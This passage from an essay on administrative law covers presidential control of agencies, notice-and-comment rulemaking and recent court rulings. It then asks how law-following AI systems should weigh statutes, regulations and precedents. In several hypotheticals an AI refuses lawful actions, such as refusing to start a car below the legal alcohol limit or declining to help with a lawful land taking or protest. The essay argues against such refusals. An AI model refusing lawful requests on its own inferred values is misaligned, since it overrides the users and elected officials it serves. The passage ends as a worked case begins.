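The order also makes the opinions of the president and the attorney general on questions of law binding on all executive branch employees in their official work. Employees may not advance a different interpretation in a regulation or in court without permission. Supporters can say that the government should not argue with itself, and that an elected president should settle such disagreements. But a president has no special skill at interpreting the Clean Air Act, and an agency's lawyers may have worked with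 it for decades.

The order cannot bind judges, who since *Loper Bright* decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges can still give weight to an agency's view, but they may give less to a reading that staff adopted because the White House required it. Presidential control can therefore reduce the authority that an agency's expertise used to give it.

Career staff may also become easier to dismiss. Gorsuch cites a 2026 regulation that moves tens of thousands of positions into a category without the usual civil-service protection. Heath's defence depends on officials who can apply shared principles under either party, and they are less likely to do so if a new president can replace them. The Court has not said whether its reasoning in *Slaughter* applies to ordinary civil servants.

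### Rules that change with the president

Showerheads show how much a rule can change when presidents control it. A 1992 statute limits a showerhead to 2.5 gallons of water a minute. Under Obama, the Department of Energy applied the limit to all of a fitting's nozzles combined. In 2020, under Trump, it applied the limit to each nozzle separately, so a shower with four nozzles could use four times as much water. Biden's administration restored the earlier definition in 2021. In April 2025 Trump ordered the department to repeal that definition and said that public comment was unnecessary because he was ordering the repeal, although the statute on agency procedure contains no exception for repeals ordered by a president.

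Engineers learned nothing between 2020 and 2021 that would explain the reversal. The two administrations disagreed about how to weigh comfort against saving water and energy, and a voter who cared about the issue could have chosen between them. But the statute had not changed, and Congress had not voted on either reading. A fitting designed in 2020 could have become unlawful before the next presidential election.

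Independent agencies changed policy too, though usually more slowly. In April 2024 the FTC's three Democrats outvoted its two Republicans to ban most agreements that stop workers from joining a competitor. A federal judge blocked the ban before it took effect. In September 2025 the FTC, by then under Republican control, abandoned its appeal. Slaughter, briefly back in office under a court order, cast the only vote against abandoning it.

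After the June 2026 ruling, a new president can remove commissioners who disagree with him before their terms end. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in a client note titled *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), expects policy to become more volatile from one president to the next. Older rules may also be less secure. Another law firm, Paul, Weiss (2026), points out that the Court did not decide whether the FTC's past rules and enforcement decisions remain valid now that its commissioners have lost their protection from removal.

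Congress could try to restore some balance through voting rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a supermajority of commissioners to approve an agency's actions, which would normally mean winning a vote from the minority party. That works only if the minority party has seats, and Trump left the dismissed Democrats' seats at the FTC empty, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Congress could also bar a commission from acting with too few members, but a president who wanted less regulation might be content to leave it unable to act.

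## Public participation and reason-giving in rulemaking

Arguments from expertise and presidential control both justify a regulation by who made it. Its defenders can also appeal to how officials made it, which is an argument from throughput legitimacy. If the people a rule will bind can object to a draft, and the agency has to answer their objections and defend its answers in court, the rule may have some claim on them even though nobody elected the officials who wrote it.

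### How notice and comment works

Suppose the Department of Labor wants to lower the four-foot threshold in its warehouse rule to three feet. It would normally go through five steps:

1. The department publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, with its legal authority and the main studies it relied on.
2. Anyone may comment, usually for 30 to 60 days. A warehouse owner might send the cost of new guardrails, and a union might send injury records.
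3. Officials consider the comments and may revise the draft. If they change it in a way nobody could have expected, they have to publish a new proposal.
4. The department publishes the final rule and its answers to the significant comments, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.
5. Anyone the rule harms can ask a court to set it aside.

An agency that wants to repeal the rule later has to go through the same steps.

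The text of the Administrative Procedure Act requires less than this, only "a concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose (U.S. Code, 2011). Judges added much of the rest in the 1970s. In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), for example, a company fought a rule requiring smoked fish to be heated enough to prevent botulism. Commenters had warned that the heat would make smoked whitefish unsaleable. The Food and Drug Administration had not answered them or disclosed its scientific data, and a federal appeals court refused to enforce the rule against whitefish.

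### Review under *State Farm*

Courts also check whether an agency's reasons make sense. The leading case began in 1977, when the Department of Transportation required new cars to have airbags or seat belts that fastened automatically. Carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of cars, and most of these belts could be detached. In 1981, under Ronald Reagan, the department repealed the requirement because it doubted that enough people would leave the belts attached.

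In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the Department of Transportation's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It held the repeal "arbitrary and capricious", the Administrative Procedure Act's term for a decision without adequate reasons. An agency fails this test if it ignores an important part of the problem, relies on factors Congress did not want it to consider, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. All nine justices faulted the department for never considering a rule that required airbags alone. Five also thought it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly.

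As Pierce (2026) recounts, Justice William Rehnquist argued in a partial dissent, joined by three colleagues, that a new administration could reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently because voters had chosen it. In *FCC v. Fox Television* (2009), the Court moved some way towards his view by holding that an agency need not prove its new policy better than the old one. The agency still needs good reasons for the new policy, so it cannot cite an election result instead of explaining the change.

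### Four accounts of why the procedure matters

In *The Reformation of American Administrative Law* (1975), Richard Stewart described the older ideal, in which agencies merely carry out choices the legislature has made, as a "transmission belt." Broad statutes left many choices open, and Stewart observed that judges had responded by letting more groups take part in agency decisions and requiring officials to consider their interests. He called this interest representation, and it turns rulemaking into a substitute for bargaining in a legislature. Stewart had doubts about it, because judges cannot easily tell who speaks for a scattered group, and hearing every interest does not settle how much weight each deserves.

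In *A Civic Republican Justification for the Bureaucratic State* (1992), Mark Seidenfeld argued that government should act on reasoned deliberation about the common good rather than treat bargaining as the goal. He thought agencies could do this better than Congress, whose members need donors and votes, or courts, which are too remote from citizens. A soot limit halfway between what coal companies and asthma patients want might be enough under interest representation, but Seidenfeld would also want the agency to explain why that limit is good for the public.

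His account leaves most of the deliberating to officials. In *Democratic Autonomy* (2002), the philosopher Henry Richardson considered this a threat to freedom, because officials who interpret a vague statute help decide what the policy is for. When the EPA chooses an "adequate" margin of safety, for instance, it is partly setting the goal. Richardson wanted citizens to share in that reasoning and saw promise in negotiated rulemaking, in which representatives of affected groups work out a draft with the agency before it publishes a proposal.

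In *The Public's Law* (2019), Blake Emerson drew on American Progressives such as John Dewey and W.E.B. Du Bois to argue that the state should secure the conditions people need to participate as equals. An open comment period does little for a night-shift worker who has never heard of the Federal Register. Emerson cited programmes such as the 1960s war on poverty, which required the "maximum feasible participation" of poor residents in local projects.

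These accounts require different kinds of public participation. On Seidenfeld's, a small number of comments could be enough if officials learned what they needed from them. Interest representation fails when an affected group is missing, and Emerson would also blame the agency for not seeking that group out.

### Who comments and whose comments count

In a 1998 study, Marissa Golden examined the comments on eleven rules from three federal agencies. Businesses, utilities and trade associations sent at least two-thirds of the comments on the environmental and road safety rules, while ordinary citizens sent almost none. The housing department heard from a wider range of people. Agencies were more likely to change a rule when commenters agreed with one another, and Golden did not find that they systematically favoured business.

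*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, reached the less comforting conclusion that agencies tended to move in the direction business wanted, but not in the direction other groups wanted. The study covered more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, recording whether each commenter wanted more or less regulation and whether the final rule had moved that way. Business sent over half of the comments. The larger sample makes this better evidence than Golden's, though agencies may have responded to business partly because it sent more useful information.

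Much of the influence on a rule comes before the public sees a draft. Wendy Wagner and colleagues studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011). Before the proposed rules were published, industry had on average about 170 times as many recorded contacts with the agency as public interest groups did. Public interest groups then commented on fewer than half of the rules. An agency that has spent months negotiating a draft with industry has less reason to change it afterwards.

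Wealth matters among organizations too. In *Inequality in Administrative Democracy*, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues analysed some 260,000 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act on financial regulation. Wealthier organizations were more likely to comment and more successful at changing the rules, partly because they could afford more sophisticated comments. Such comments may deserve more attention, but some organizations can pay for them more easily than others. On this evidence, notice and comment does badly on political equality.

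### The fake net neutrality comments

Advocacy groups sometimes try to make up for this by generating large numbers of comments. In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, and received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel 2021).

The broadband industry paid for a campaign to show public support for repealing net neutrality, and about 8.5 million of the fake comments to the FCC came from it. The industry's money went to marketing firms that were supposed to get real people's consent. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) notes that investigators found no evidence that the internet providers knew about the fraud. A single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million fake comments opposing repeal, according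 to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

A Stanford University study found about 800,000 uniquely worded comments, 99.7 percent of which opposed the repeal of net neutrality rules. The FCC went ahead anyway, which it was entitled to do because a comment period is not a vote and commenters are not a random sample of the public. The fraudulent comments therefore weakened the repeal's legal basis less than a rigged election would weaken a statute's. But officials cannot fairly cite millions of comments as public support if they dismiss the count when comments oppose them.

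### Rules without prior comment

An agency may skip prior comment for "good cause", meaning that the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) notes that agencies regularly use the exception. They often issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and invite comments afterwards. For uncontroversial changes they may use a direct final rule, which they withdraw if anyone raises a serious objection.

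The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counts 128 major rules that agencies issued in these two ways, with no earlier proposal, between January 2013 and January 2025. That was about 11 percent of all major rules, and 55 of the 128 were responses to COVID-19. Agencies asked for comments on 115 of the 116 interim rules. But they never followed 64 of them with another final rule, so GAO could not tell whether anyone had considered the comments on those rules.

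President Trump's second administration has used the exceptions to notice and comment more aggressively. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz 2026) cites a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which found that about 31 percent of final rules between 20 January and 31 July 2025 skipped the process. That share is not unusual in itself. GAO reported in 2012 that agencies issued about 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of other rules without a proposal between 2003 and 2010.

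Agencies' reasons for skipping public comment have changed more. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to repeal regulations that conflicted with recent Supreme Court decisions, and to skip comment where the good cause exception allowed it. A post on Notice & Comment argues that this may succeed, since keeping an unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest. Another post there replies that comment is "unnecessary" only for trivial changes. The reply is more convincing, because the agency itself has decided that the rule is unlawful, and commenters might show that the agency is wrong or that a smaller change would be enough. Hart-Curran and Kranz found that few agencies had relied on the theory. Nobody sued over the showerhead repeal, perhaps because almost all showerheads already met the old standard.

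### How courts responded

Judges have often enforced the comment requirement, but an agency can sometimes get what it wants before they rule. In September 2025 the Department of Transportation restricted commercial driving licences for people who do not permanently live in the United States, citing public safety as its reason for not waiting for public comment. The D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, suspended the interim rule. The department had admitted that it lacked sufficient evidence linking where drivers came from to how safely they drove. According to Notice & Comment, Judge Karen Henderson dissented because announcing the rule in advance could have set off a rush of applications.

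After considering the comments, the department published a final rule in February 2026 that kept the restrictions with minor revisions (Federal Register, *Restoring Integrity to the Issuance of Non-Domiciled Commercial Drivers Licenses (CDL)*, 2026). The drivers had gained a delay of a few months. According to a brief by the Congressional Hispanic Caucus (2026), the court put the challenge to the interim rule on hold while it considered the final one.

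In July 2025 the EPA postponed several limits on steel mills' toxic emissions until April 2027 because it thought the mills could not comply in time. People living near the mills had no chance to comment first. The EPA confirmed the new dates in December after reading comments, and the D.C. Circuit upheld them in July 2026. Judge Rao (2026), in *Clean Air Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, held that the final rule had superseded the complaint about procedure, so the court did not decide whether the EPA had good cause to skip comment initially. If courts usually take this approach, an agency risks little by acting first and taking comments later.

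Other challengers have been more successful. A district court struck down parts of a February 2026 rule that would have ended most immigration appeals without a full review, and the government has appealed. The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026) reports that a judge in Massachusetts rejected a $100,000 fee on skilled-worker visa applications, partly because there had been no comment period, although another court had upheld the fee.

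The EPA also tried to get rid of its 2024 limit on fine particles through the courts instead of proposing a repeal. It joined the states and companies that were suing it and asked the judges to cancel the rule. The judges unanimously refused in June 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot* (2026). The agency can still propose a higher limit, but it will have to answer the scientists who supported the lower one.

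Democratic administrations have taken shortcuts too. Under President Biden, the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for stoves by direct final rule, which the statute allows when a group that fairly represents the different points of view proposes the standard. The Fifth Circuit (2026) struck the standards down in August. Supporters included California, Massachusetts and New York, and KSL's *US appeals court voids Biden-era efficiency rule for stoves, ovens* quotes the court's view that nobody could say "with a straight face" that they represented the whole country. Stewart had anticipated that an agency relying on representatives would have to decide whom they represent.

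The safeguard in the direct final procedure worked in July 2026, when the Department of Energy withdrew a rule that would have made 21 sets of its regulations expire after a year unless it renewed them. National Law Review's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* explains that critical comments forced the withdrawal, but that the department can still adopt the plan through the ordinary procedure.

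Agencies are also giving up comment periods they used to hold voluntarily. The statute exempts rules about grants, loans, benefits and contracts, but for decades several departments took comments on them anyway. The health department stopped in March 2025. The Small Business Administration followed in August 2026 without taking comments on the change, which it estimated would save $32,340 a year (Mondaq, *SBA Publishes Final Rule Eliminating Long-Standing Notice And Comment Procedures*). In November a judge let the Department of Labor finalize a six-year-old proposal without asking for new comments (Brill, 2026, *DOL Prevails Over AFL-CIO's Union Disclosure Rule Challenge*).

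The remedy for inadequate public comment may become narrower. Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur* reports that the administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may cancel a rule for everyone. If they may not, a rule made without proper comment could still bind people who did not sue.

### Language models in rulemaking

In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's request to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health care for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments the federal government received. Weiss then told officials what he had done and withdrew the comments. People he tested could tell his comments from real ones only about half the time, no better than guessing. The fake net neutrality comments were easier to find because so many repeated the same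 wording.

The same technology could help a tenant or a small shop write the kind of detailed comment that agencies take seriously. That would answer part of Emerson's complaint, although trade associations can use the technology too, and they have better data for their comments.

Agencies have long used software to group duplicate comments. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider public comments, but a model that summarizes a million of them may leave out the one that contains new evidence. A court would probably notice the omission only if the person who sent that comment sued.

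Officials have begun using AI models to review and draft regulations. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting unit, had built a tool to identify regulations that no statute required. The housing department had used it on more than 1,000 sections of its regulations, and an employee said the tool had misread some of them. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini, and that its chief lawyer wanted rules that were merely good enough.

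A court reviewing a rule would look at the reasons given for it, whether a person or an AI model wrote the first draft. But a model can write a plausible justification for almost any decision, including one that officials made for other reasons. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived. Judges rarely have such evidence, and fluent drafting could make a false reason harder to detect.

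### Consultation in the European Union

The European Commission consults the public before it proposes major EU legislation, usually for twelve weeks, and accepts comments on many draft regulations for four weeks. In 2018 it asked the public whether the EU should stop changing the clocks twice a year. Of the 4.6 million replies, 84 percent favoured stopping. About 70 percent of the replies came from Germany, which has less than a fifth of the EU's population. The Commission proposed ending the clock changes and the European Parliament agreed, but national governments have not agreed.

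The participants in that consultation were very unrepresentative of the public, but elected bodies still had to approve the result. Unequal participation is therefore less worrying here than for an American regulation, which can take effect without another vote. It is more of a concern for regulations the Commission issues itself.

Commenters also have less legal power in the EU than in the United States. EU institutions must give reasons for their acts, but courts do not generally require the Commission to answer each significant comment. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, found that the Commission had broken its own consultation rules when it rushed out proposals, including one to reduce companies' sustainability reporting duties. The Commission had claimed urgency, much as American agencies claim good cause. The Ombudsman could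 only make recommendations, whereas an American court could have set a regulation aside.

### When few people take part

Most rules attract little attention, and the people who comment are not typical of those the rules bind, so notice and comment cannot plausibly be said to make the public the author of a rule or show that it agreed to it. But an agency's duty to give reasons does not depend on how many people take part. One commenter with good evidence can force the agency to deal with a problem, and its response may protect people who never heard of the proposal. This resembles the hearing that Harel and Kahana thought courts owe to anyone whose rights are at stake.

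Because of this protection, agencies may spend years preparing a rule to withstand a court challenge, or avoid making one, and the people waiting for it can seldom speed it up by suing. Judges also decide which reasons are good enough. In *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (2008), Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein found that Republican appointees were more likely to reject liberal agency decisions, while Democratic appointees were more likely to reject conservative ones. Even a fair judge can only rule out unreasonable answers, and neither giving reasons nor expertise can settle how much risk the public should accept.

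Even when the public can comment on a proposed rule, the agency still needs authority from a statute to issue it, and officials whom voters can hold responsible through the president. The comment process adds a check on arbitrary decisions. A rule issued without comment lacks that check unless the agency later answers its critics with an open mind.

Courts can make an agency answer an objection without making it change its rule, as the net neutrality repeal shows. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the repeal despite the millions of comments against it. But Santa Clara County in California, among others, had warned that internet providers could slow the connections its emergency services relied on. The court found that the FCC had not properly considered public safety and ordered it to do so. In 2020 the FCC took more comments, answered the objection and kept the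 repeal.

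## Whether AI systems should give all three kinds of law the same deference

Judges and agencies have some democratic credentials, but usually fewer than an elected legislature. Researchers who want AI systems to draw on law therefore have to decide whether a system should defer to a precedent or a regulation as much as to a statute. Few address the question directly, though most take a position in passing.

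### What the proposals imply

Nay comes closest to a ranking. He considers legislation the best record of what citizens value and opinion polls probably the second best, because polls cover only mainstream issues and their results depend heavily on wording. In his account, case law plays a supporting role and can teach a system how to apply a statute's general directive to particular facts. Regulations, which he notes are written by experts, help show how much risk a society accepts in return for some benefit. He suggests that newer statutes may better reflect current public attitudes, but leaves open how much weight each piece of public law should get. He also wants any weighting method to consider whether a law expresses the views of historically marginalized groups.

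In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) directly compares the legitimacy of statutes, common law and regulations. He argues that in democratic countries law has a better claim to political legitimacy than any competing set of rules, and that this claim is strongest for statutes but extends "to a certain extent" to common law and regulations. He doesn't turn this comparison into a rule for AI systems. When he considers which laws a system might sometimes risk breaking, he suggests that it focus on obeying those that carry meaningful penalties and are regularly enforced. A regulation on toxic waste would then matter more than a statute against adultery that no prosecutor has used for decades.

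O'Keefe and colleagues also think it much more important for an AI agent to obey the Constitution and the ban on murder than the rules on jaywalking, even though elected legislators and councils write the jaywalking rules. Their ranking therefore depends on something other than who wrote the law. They think courts make the law more legitimate because judges can strike down statutes that violate basic rights, though Bickel saw that power as a problem for democracy.

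Kolt and colleagues attribute legitimacy to the legal system as a whole. Citizens can write to legislators, comment on draft regulations and serve on juries, and officials often have to give reasons for their decisions. The paper sets out five choices for a developer: which jurisdiction's law applies, which areas of law to include, how to interpret them, how certain compliance must be, and how to enforce it. The list does not include whether to treat rules differently according to which body made them. Jeffrey Johnston's *A Case for AI Safety via Law* (2023) similarly lists constitutions, statutes, decrees, regulations and court decisions side by side.

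*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes a judge who starts with statutes and constitutions, looks to precedents for their meaning, and turns to justice or policy when the precedents support more than one answer. This order of reasoning doesn't imply that precedents deserve less respect than statutes and constitutions. The paper also extends to AI Bickel's worry that anyone with the power to decide may use it against the wishes of the people affected. An AI system that fills gaps in the law has that power without the nomination and Senate vote that a federal judge needs.

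### What developers tell their models

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec requires its models to comply with applicable law, without distinguishing statutes from regulations or case law. OpenAI does rank private instructions by author. Its own rules take priority over instructions from businesses that build on its models, which take priority over instructions from users. Kolt and colleagues describe this "chain of command" as a hierarchy of rules, and point out that hard questions remain about which value should take priority when several conflict. Ranking by author is therefore familiar to developers, although OpenAI does not apply it to public law.

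Anthropic's revised constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, no longer incorporates the legal texts the first version drew on. It includes the rule of law and legitimate authority among many values Claude should weigh. It also explains how to judge whether someone is gaining power legitimately, by considering whether the process is fair and open and whether elections, courts or a free press can hold that person to account. These tests resemble the ones political theorists use for sources of law, but Anthropic applies them to people seeking power and doesn't use them to rank a statute above an agency rule.

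### The argument for equal deference

Equal deference doesn't mean ignoring the law's own order, in which a statute prevails over a conflicting regulation. It means that an AI system applies this order and adds no discount of its own. The argument runs as follows:

1. Elected legislatures set up courts and agencies and give them the power to make and interpret law.
2. A valid rule made under that power binds people as fully as a statute.
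3. A developer or AI system that gives the rule less force is deciding which lawmakers count.
4. Nobody elected the developer or the system, or authorized either to decide this.
5. AI systems should therefore give every valid rule the force that the legal system gives it.

The first premise is too simple. The Constitution provides for the Supreme Court, and Congress never voted to give the justices the last word on what the Constitution means. Many grants of power to agencies are old and hard to take back. But the argument requires only that courts and agencies have some lawful authorization, which is the easiest democratic test to pass.

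Critics of the second premise can point to laws so unjust that no person or machine should carry them out. Such laws are a reason to test laws for injustice, but whether a law came from a legislature, a court or an agency is a poor test, since legislatures passed the segregation laws. Boeglin adds that the remedy for flawed law is to reform it for everyone instead of giving AI a separate set of rules.

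The third premise is strong when a system has to decide whether to obey a rule. It is much weaker when a system learns from law, because even a developer who refuses to rank the sources ends up giving some more weight than others. Agencies write far more rules than Congress, so if training gave every federal regulation and statute from 2025 equal weight, about 97 percent of the examples would come from agencies, not counting court opinions. Weighting by length or importance would produce a different mix.

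A defender of source weighting could answer the fourth premise by asking a legislature to set or approve the weights. Without that approval, a developer could at least publish its weights and answer objections, as an agency does with a draft rule. Outsiders would then be heard, but they would have no power to replace the people who chose the weights.

### The argument for source weighting

The opposing argument starts from the reason that advocates of legal alignment most often give for using law:

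1. Law deserves to shape an AI system's values because the people it binds helped to make it through democratic institutions.
2. They have more say over some kinds of law than over others.
3. Where this reason for deference is weaker, the deference should be weaker too.
4. AI systems should therefore give more weight to the kinds of law over which people have more say.

The first premise leaves out other reasons to follow the law. Drivers in the United States should keep to the right no matter who made the rule, because everyone else does. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate when people would do better by following it than by relying on their own judgment. On his view, a hospital's AI system should respect a regulator's dose limit for a drug if the regulator knows more about the drug than the hospital does.

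Boeglin gives three further reasons for AI systems to follow the law: doing so protects developers from liability, centuries of disputes have tested legal rules in practice, and law provides many worked examples on which lawyers largely agree. As evidence of agreement, he notes that appeals courts affirm over 90 percent of federal trial court decisions. That figure probably exaggerates the agreement, because appeals judges defer to trial courts on many points and some appeals are hopeless. Even so, case law arguably offers better-tested rules and clearer examples than statutes do, so a developer who cared most about these might rank judges above legislators.

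A supporter of source weighting can reply that these are reasons to obey a law or learn from it, but don't show whose values it should express. As with the EPA's limit on fine particles, the drug regulator's expertise is a better reason to trust its estimate of harm than to accept its view of how much harm is tolerable.

The second premise is true, but the kind of law is only a rough guide to the public's role. In 2022, Kansas voters chose to keep a court ruling on abortion. Connecticut's 1879 ban on contraception was a statute, but it remained in force after the people who had elected the legislators behind it were dead. Giving every statute more weight than every precedent would wrongly favor the Connecticut ban over the Kansas ruling. Spending laws can also mislead. Boeglin suggests that a system might infer from them that society values subsidies for local sports teams more than subsidies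 for graffiti artists, but elected officials sometimes approve stadium subsidies because an owner has threatened to move the team.

The third premise is the weakest. A statute that passes the Senate by one vote binds people as firmly as one that passes unanimously. Democratic credentials may therefore work as a threshold, so that any rule with enough of them binds in full. The margin matters more to someone who wants to know what the public thinks, since a unanimous vote is usually better evidence of broad support than a narrow one.

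### Limits and evidence

This difference suggests a middle position. An AI system would give full legal force to every valid rule that limits what it may do, but when it used laws as evidence of what people value, it would weight them by who made them and how. This position is compatible with both Nay, who ranks laws mainly as evidence, and O'Keefe and colleagues, who mainly want limits on conduct.

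Suppose an AI system is estimating whether most people in a state object to employers reading workers' private messages, and it starts at 50 percent. If the legislature would ban the practice with a probability of 60 percent when most people object and 10 percent when they do not, a statutory ban raises the estimate to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86 percent. Judges follow public opinion less closely, so suppose the corresponding figures for a court are 50 and 30 percent. The same ban from a court then raises the estimate to only 63 percent, but an employer's AI system would have to obey either ban.

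The weights in this example depend on how closely a lawmaker follows public opinion, not on its authority to make law. A recent referendum would be excellent evidence of public opinion. An old statute might be poor evidence if it survives only because its opponents can't repeal it. A good poll can be better evidence than a statute or a ruling, even though it has no legal force. A developer would therefore have to consider each law's age, the margin by which it passed and whether anyone has reconsidered it. This gives the developer more discretion, which was the original complaint against source weighting.

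The values an AI system infers from law are safer as a guide to advice, and to choices the user has left open, than as a reason to refuse something lawful. Boeglin discusses an old distinction between rules to guide the public and rules for when officials should punish. Nearly every state treats a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent as drunk driving, but the message to drivers is not to drive drunk at all. An assistant could sensibly suggest a taxi to someone at 0.07 who felt fine. If it controlled the car and refused to start it for that reason alone, it would be enforcing a stricter limit than the legislature chose.

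Limits and evidence are hardest to separate when a rule is vague. A duty of "reasonable care" limits conduct, but its content comes largely from earlier cases. If a binding precedent settles what care a supermarket owes its customers, an AI system should treat that precedent as part of the limit. Precedents from other states are only evidence of what reasonable people might expect, and they mostly show what judges expect. Even under the middle position, therefore, some judicial values will bind an AI system.

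### A regulation under challenge

An AI system preparing an air permit application for a new factory in early 2026 would have had to make it comply with the EPA's 2024 limit on fine particles, which was still in force even though the agency was asking a court to cancel it. The system should also have told the owner about the lawsuit, because it could affect decisions about equipment that lasts for decades.

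In 2022 Cullen O'Keefe proposed a more flexible procedure, which Boeglin reproduces. An AI system would refuse clearly illegal actions. If an action might be illegal, it would ask a human or AI adviser about the likely legal consequences and weigh them against the benefit to its user. This works well when the uncertainty is about what a rule means, but badly when it is about enforcement, because the adviser may predict that an agency won't punish breaches of a rule it wants to abolish. Software across an industry could then stop following a regulation that the agency had not repealed, without anyone having had a chance to comment.

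The particle limit is less useful as evidence than as a rule. A town in another country that wanted to set its own limit could learn a lot from the EPA's estimates of deaths and costs. It should give much less weight to the number the agency chose, because that number reflects one administration's view of acceptable risk and the next administration rejected it.

Strict obedience can make flawed rules harder to challenge. The company in *Nova Scotia Food Products* broke the government's smoked-fish rule before showing in court that the rule had been made badly. If the smokehouse had been run by software that always followed the rule, the judges might never have considered the company's objections. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve, and they leave open how much an AI agent should allow. Companies can often sue before they break a rule,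 which reduces the problem, but a small firm may not be able to afford a lawsuit.

### Courts that disagree

Federal courts have disagreed about whether Netflix had to make its streaming service accessible to deaf customers. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 bars discrimination in places open to the public. In 2012 a federal judge in Massachusetts held that the Act could cover a business that operates only online. In 2015 a federal appeals court in California held that the Act did not cover Netflix, because its service had no connection to a physical place. Each court followed its own region's precedents.

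Giving different kinds of law different weight can't settle this disagreement, because unelected federal judges made both decisions by interpreting the same statute. Congress did not consider streaming in 1990, so neither ruling is good evidence of what the public wanted. Under the legal system's own rules, an AI system should follow the law of the place concerned. Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do this using location data and regularly updated databases of local law. But they list several places whose law might apply, including where the system operates, where its user is and where the people affected live.

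When regional courts disagree, an agent that builds one website for the whole country may have to follow the stricter ruling everywhere, so a court in one region can set the standard for people who live under different precedents. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about an extreme case in which one district judge could change how every law-following AI system interprets a law. They suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of district judges drawn at random from around the country. A panel would reduce the influence of one judge's unusual views, but voters would have no more control over its members than over a single judge.

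They also consider having a system predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to ignore improper influences, such as the chance of bribing a judge. This is reasonable when no local court has decided the question. But if a local court has ruled, a system that followed its own forecast of a future Supreme Court decision would ignore law already in force.

### An executive order

An executive order is an instruction from the president, not a statute, a regulation or case law, and it binds private citizens only if the Constitution or a statute gives him the power to bind them. President Trump imposed his 2025 tariffs by executive order, and the government collected them until the Supreme Court ruled against him in 2026. Before that ruling, an AI system that handled a company's imports should have paid the tariffs and preserved any right to a refund. Obeying was tolerable because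 a court can order the government to return money, but obeying an order that took away people's freedom would be harder to justify.

The problem is more serious inside the government. Executive Order 14215 tells executive branch employees to follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law. O'Keefe and colleagues ask, but don't answer, whether a statute could require the government's AI agents to refuse a presidential interpretation in some circumstances, or whether this would intrude on the president's authority. Predicting a court's decision is little help, because many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court.

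Equal deference doesn't resolve the conflict, which is over who decides what the law means. An agent could at least obey any court judgment that binds its agency, even if the president disagreed. Where no judgment existed, it could follow his interpretation unless it was clearly wrong. This would still give the president more power over agents than he has over human staff, because agents would accept any arguable reading, while officials who doubt an order can delay, complain to Congress or resign.

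An executive order that carries out a promise that dominated an election campaign is some evidence of what voters wanted. An order that the president never mentioned to voters is much weaker evidence of public values, and his successor can revoke it without asking Congress.

### A precedent that most people reject

In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take people's homes for a redevelopment plan that included private businesses. The city expected the plan to bring jobs and tax revenue. In polls, more than 80 percent of Americans disapproved of the decision, and over forty states later changed their laws on such takings.

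An AI system that advises a city on acquiring land should follow the state's restrictions on takings. New York passed no comparable reform, so a taking like the one in *Kelo* may be lawful there. *Kelo* upheld a government's choice, so a system that refused to help because of the polls would be overruling the elected officials who wanted the project. Residents can vote those officials out, but they have no similar way to remove the system's developer.

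*Kelo* is poor evidence of how the public thinks governments should treat homeowners. The law professor Ilya Somin found that many of the state laws passed in response did little to stop takings for economic development, even though those laws look like much better evidence than the ruling. Legislators had an incentive to respond to public anger, but also to keep a power that cities and developers valued. An AI system that counted these laws without examining what they changed would misjudge what voters had obtained.

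Public opinion is an even less reliable guide when a precedent protects a minority. *Texas v. Johnson* limits what governments may do to people who burn the flag in protest. If a system discounted the ruling because most people disliked it, it might refuse to help organize a lawful protest. Giving the precedent full force prevents that mistake, but it doesn't stop a system from adopting the majority's disapproval. In 1968, a year after *Loving v. Virginia*, a Gallup poll found that 73 percent of Americans disapproved of marriages between Black and white people. A system that followed the middle position would have correctly told an interracial couple that they could marry, but it might also have advised them not to.

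## A worked case: tenant screening and indirect discrimination in housing

Suppose an American landlord uses an AI system to score apartment applicants. The system is not given their race, but it rejects Black applicants more often than white ones. The federal statute's wording does not clearly settle whether this is illegal. The Supreme Court decided the general question five to four, and the federal housing agency has issued or proposed a different rule each time the presidency changed hands.

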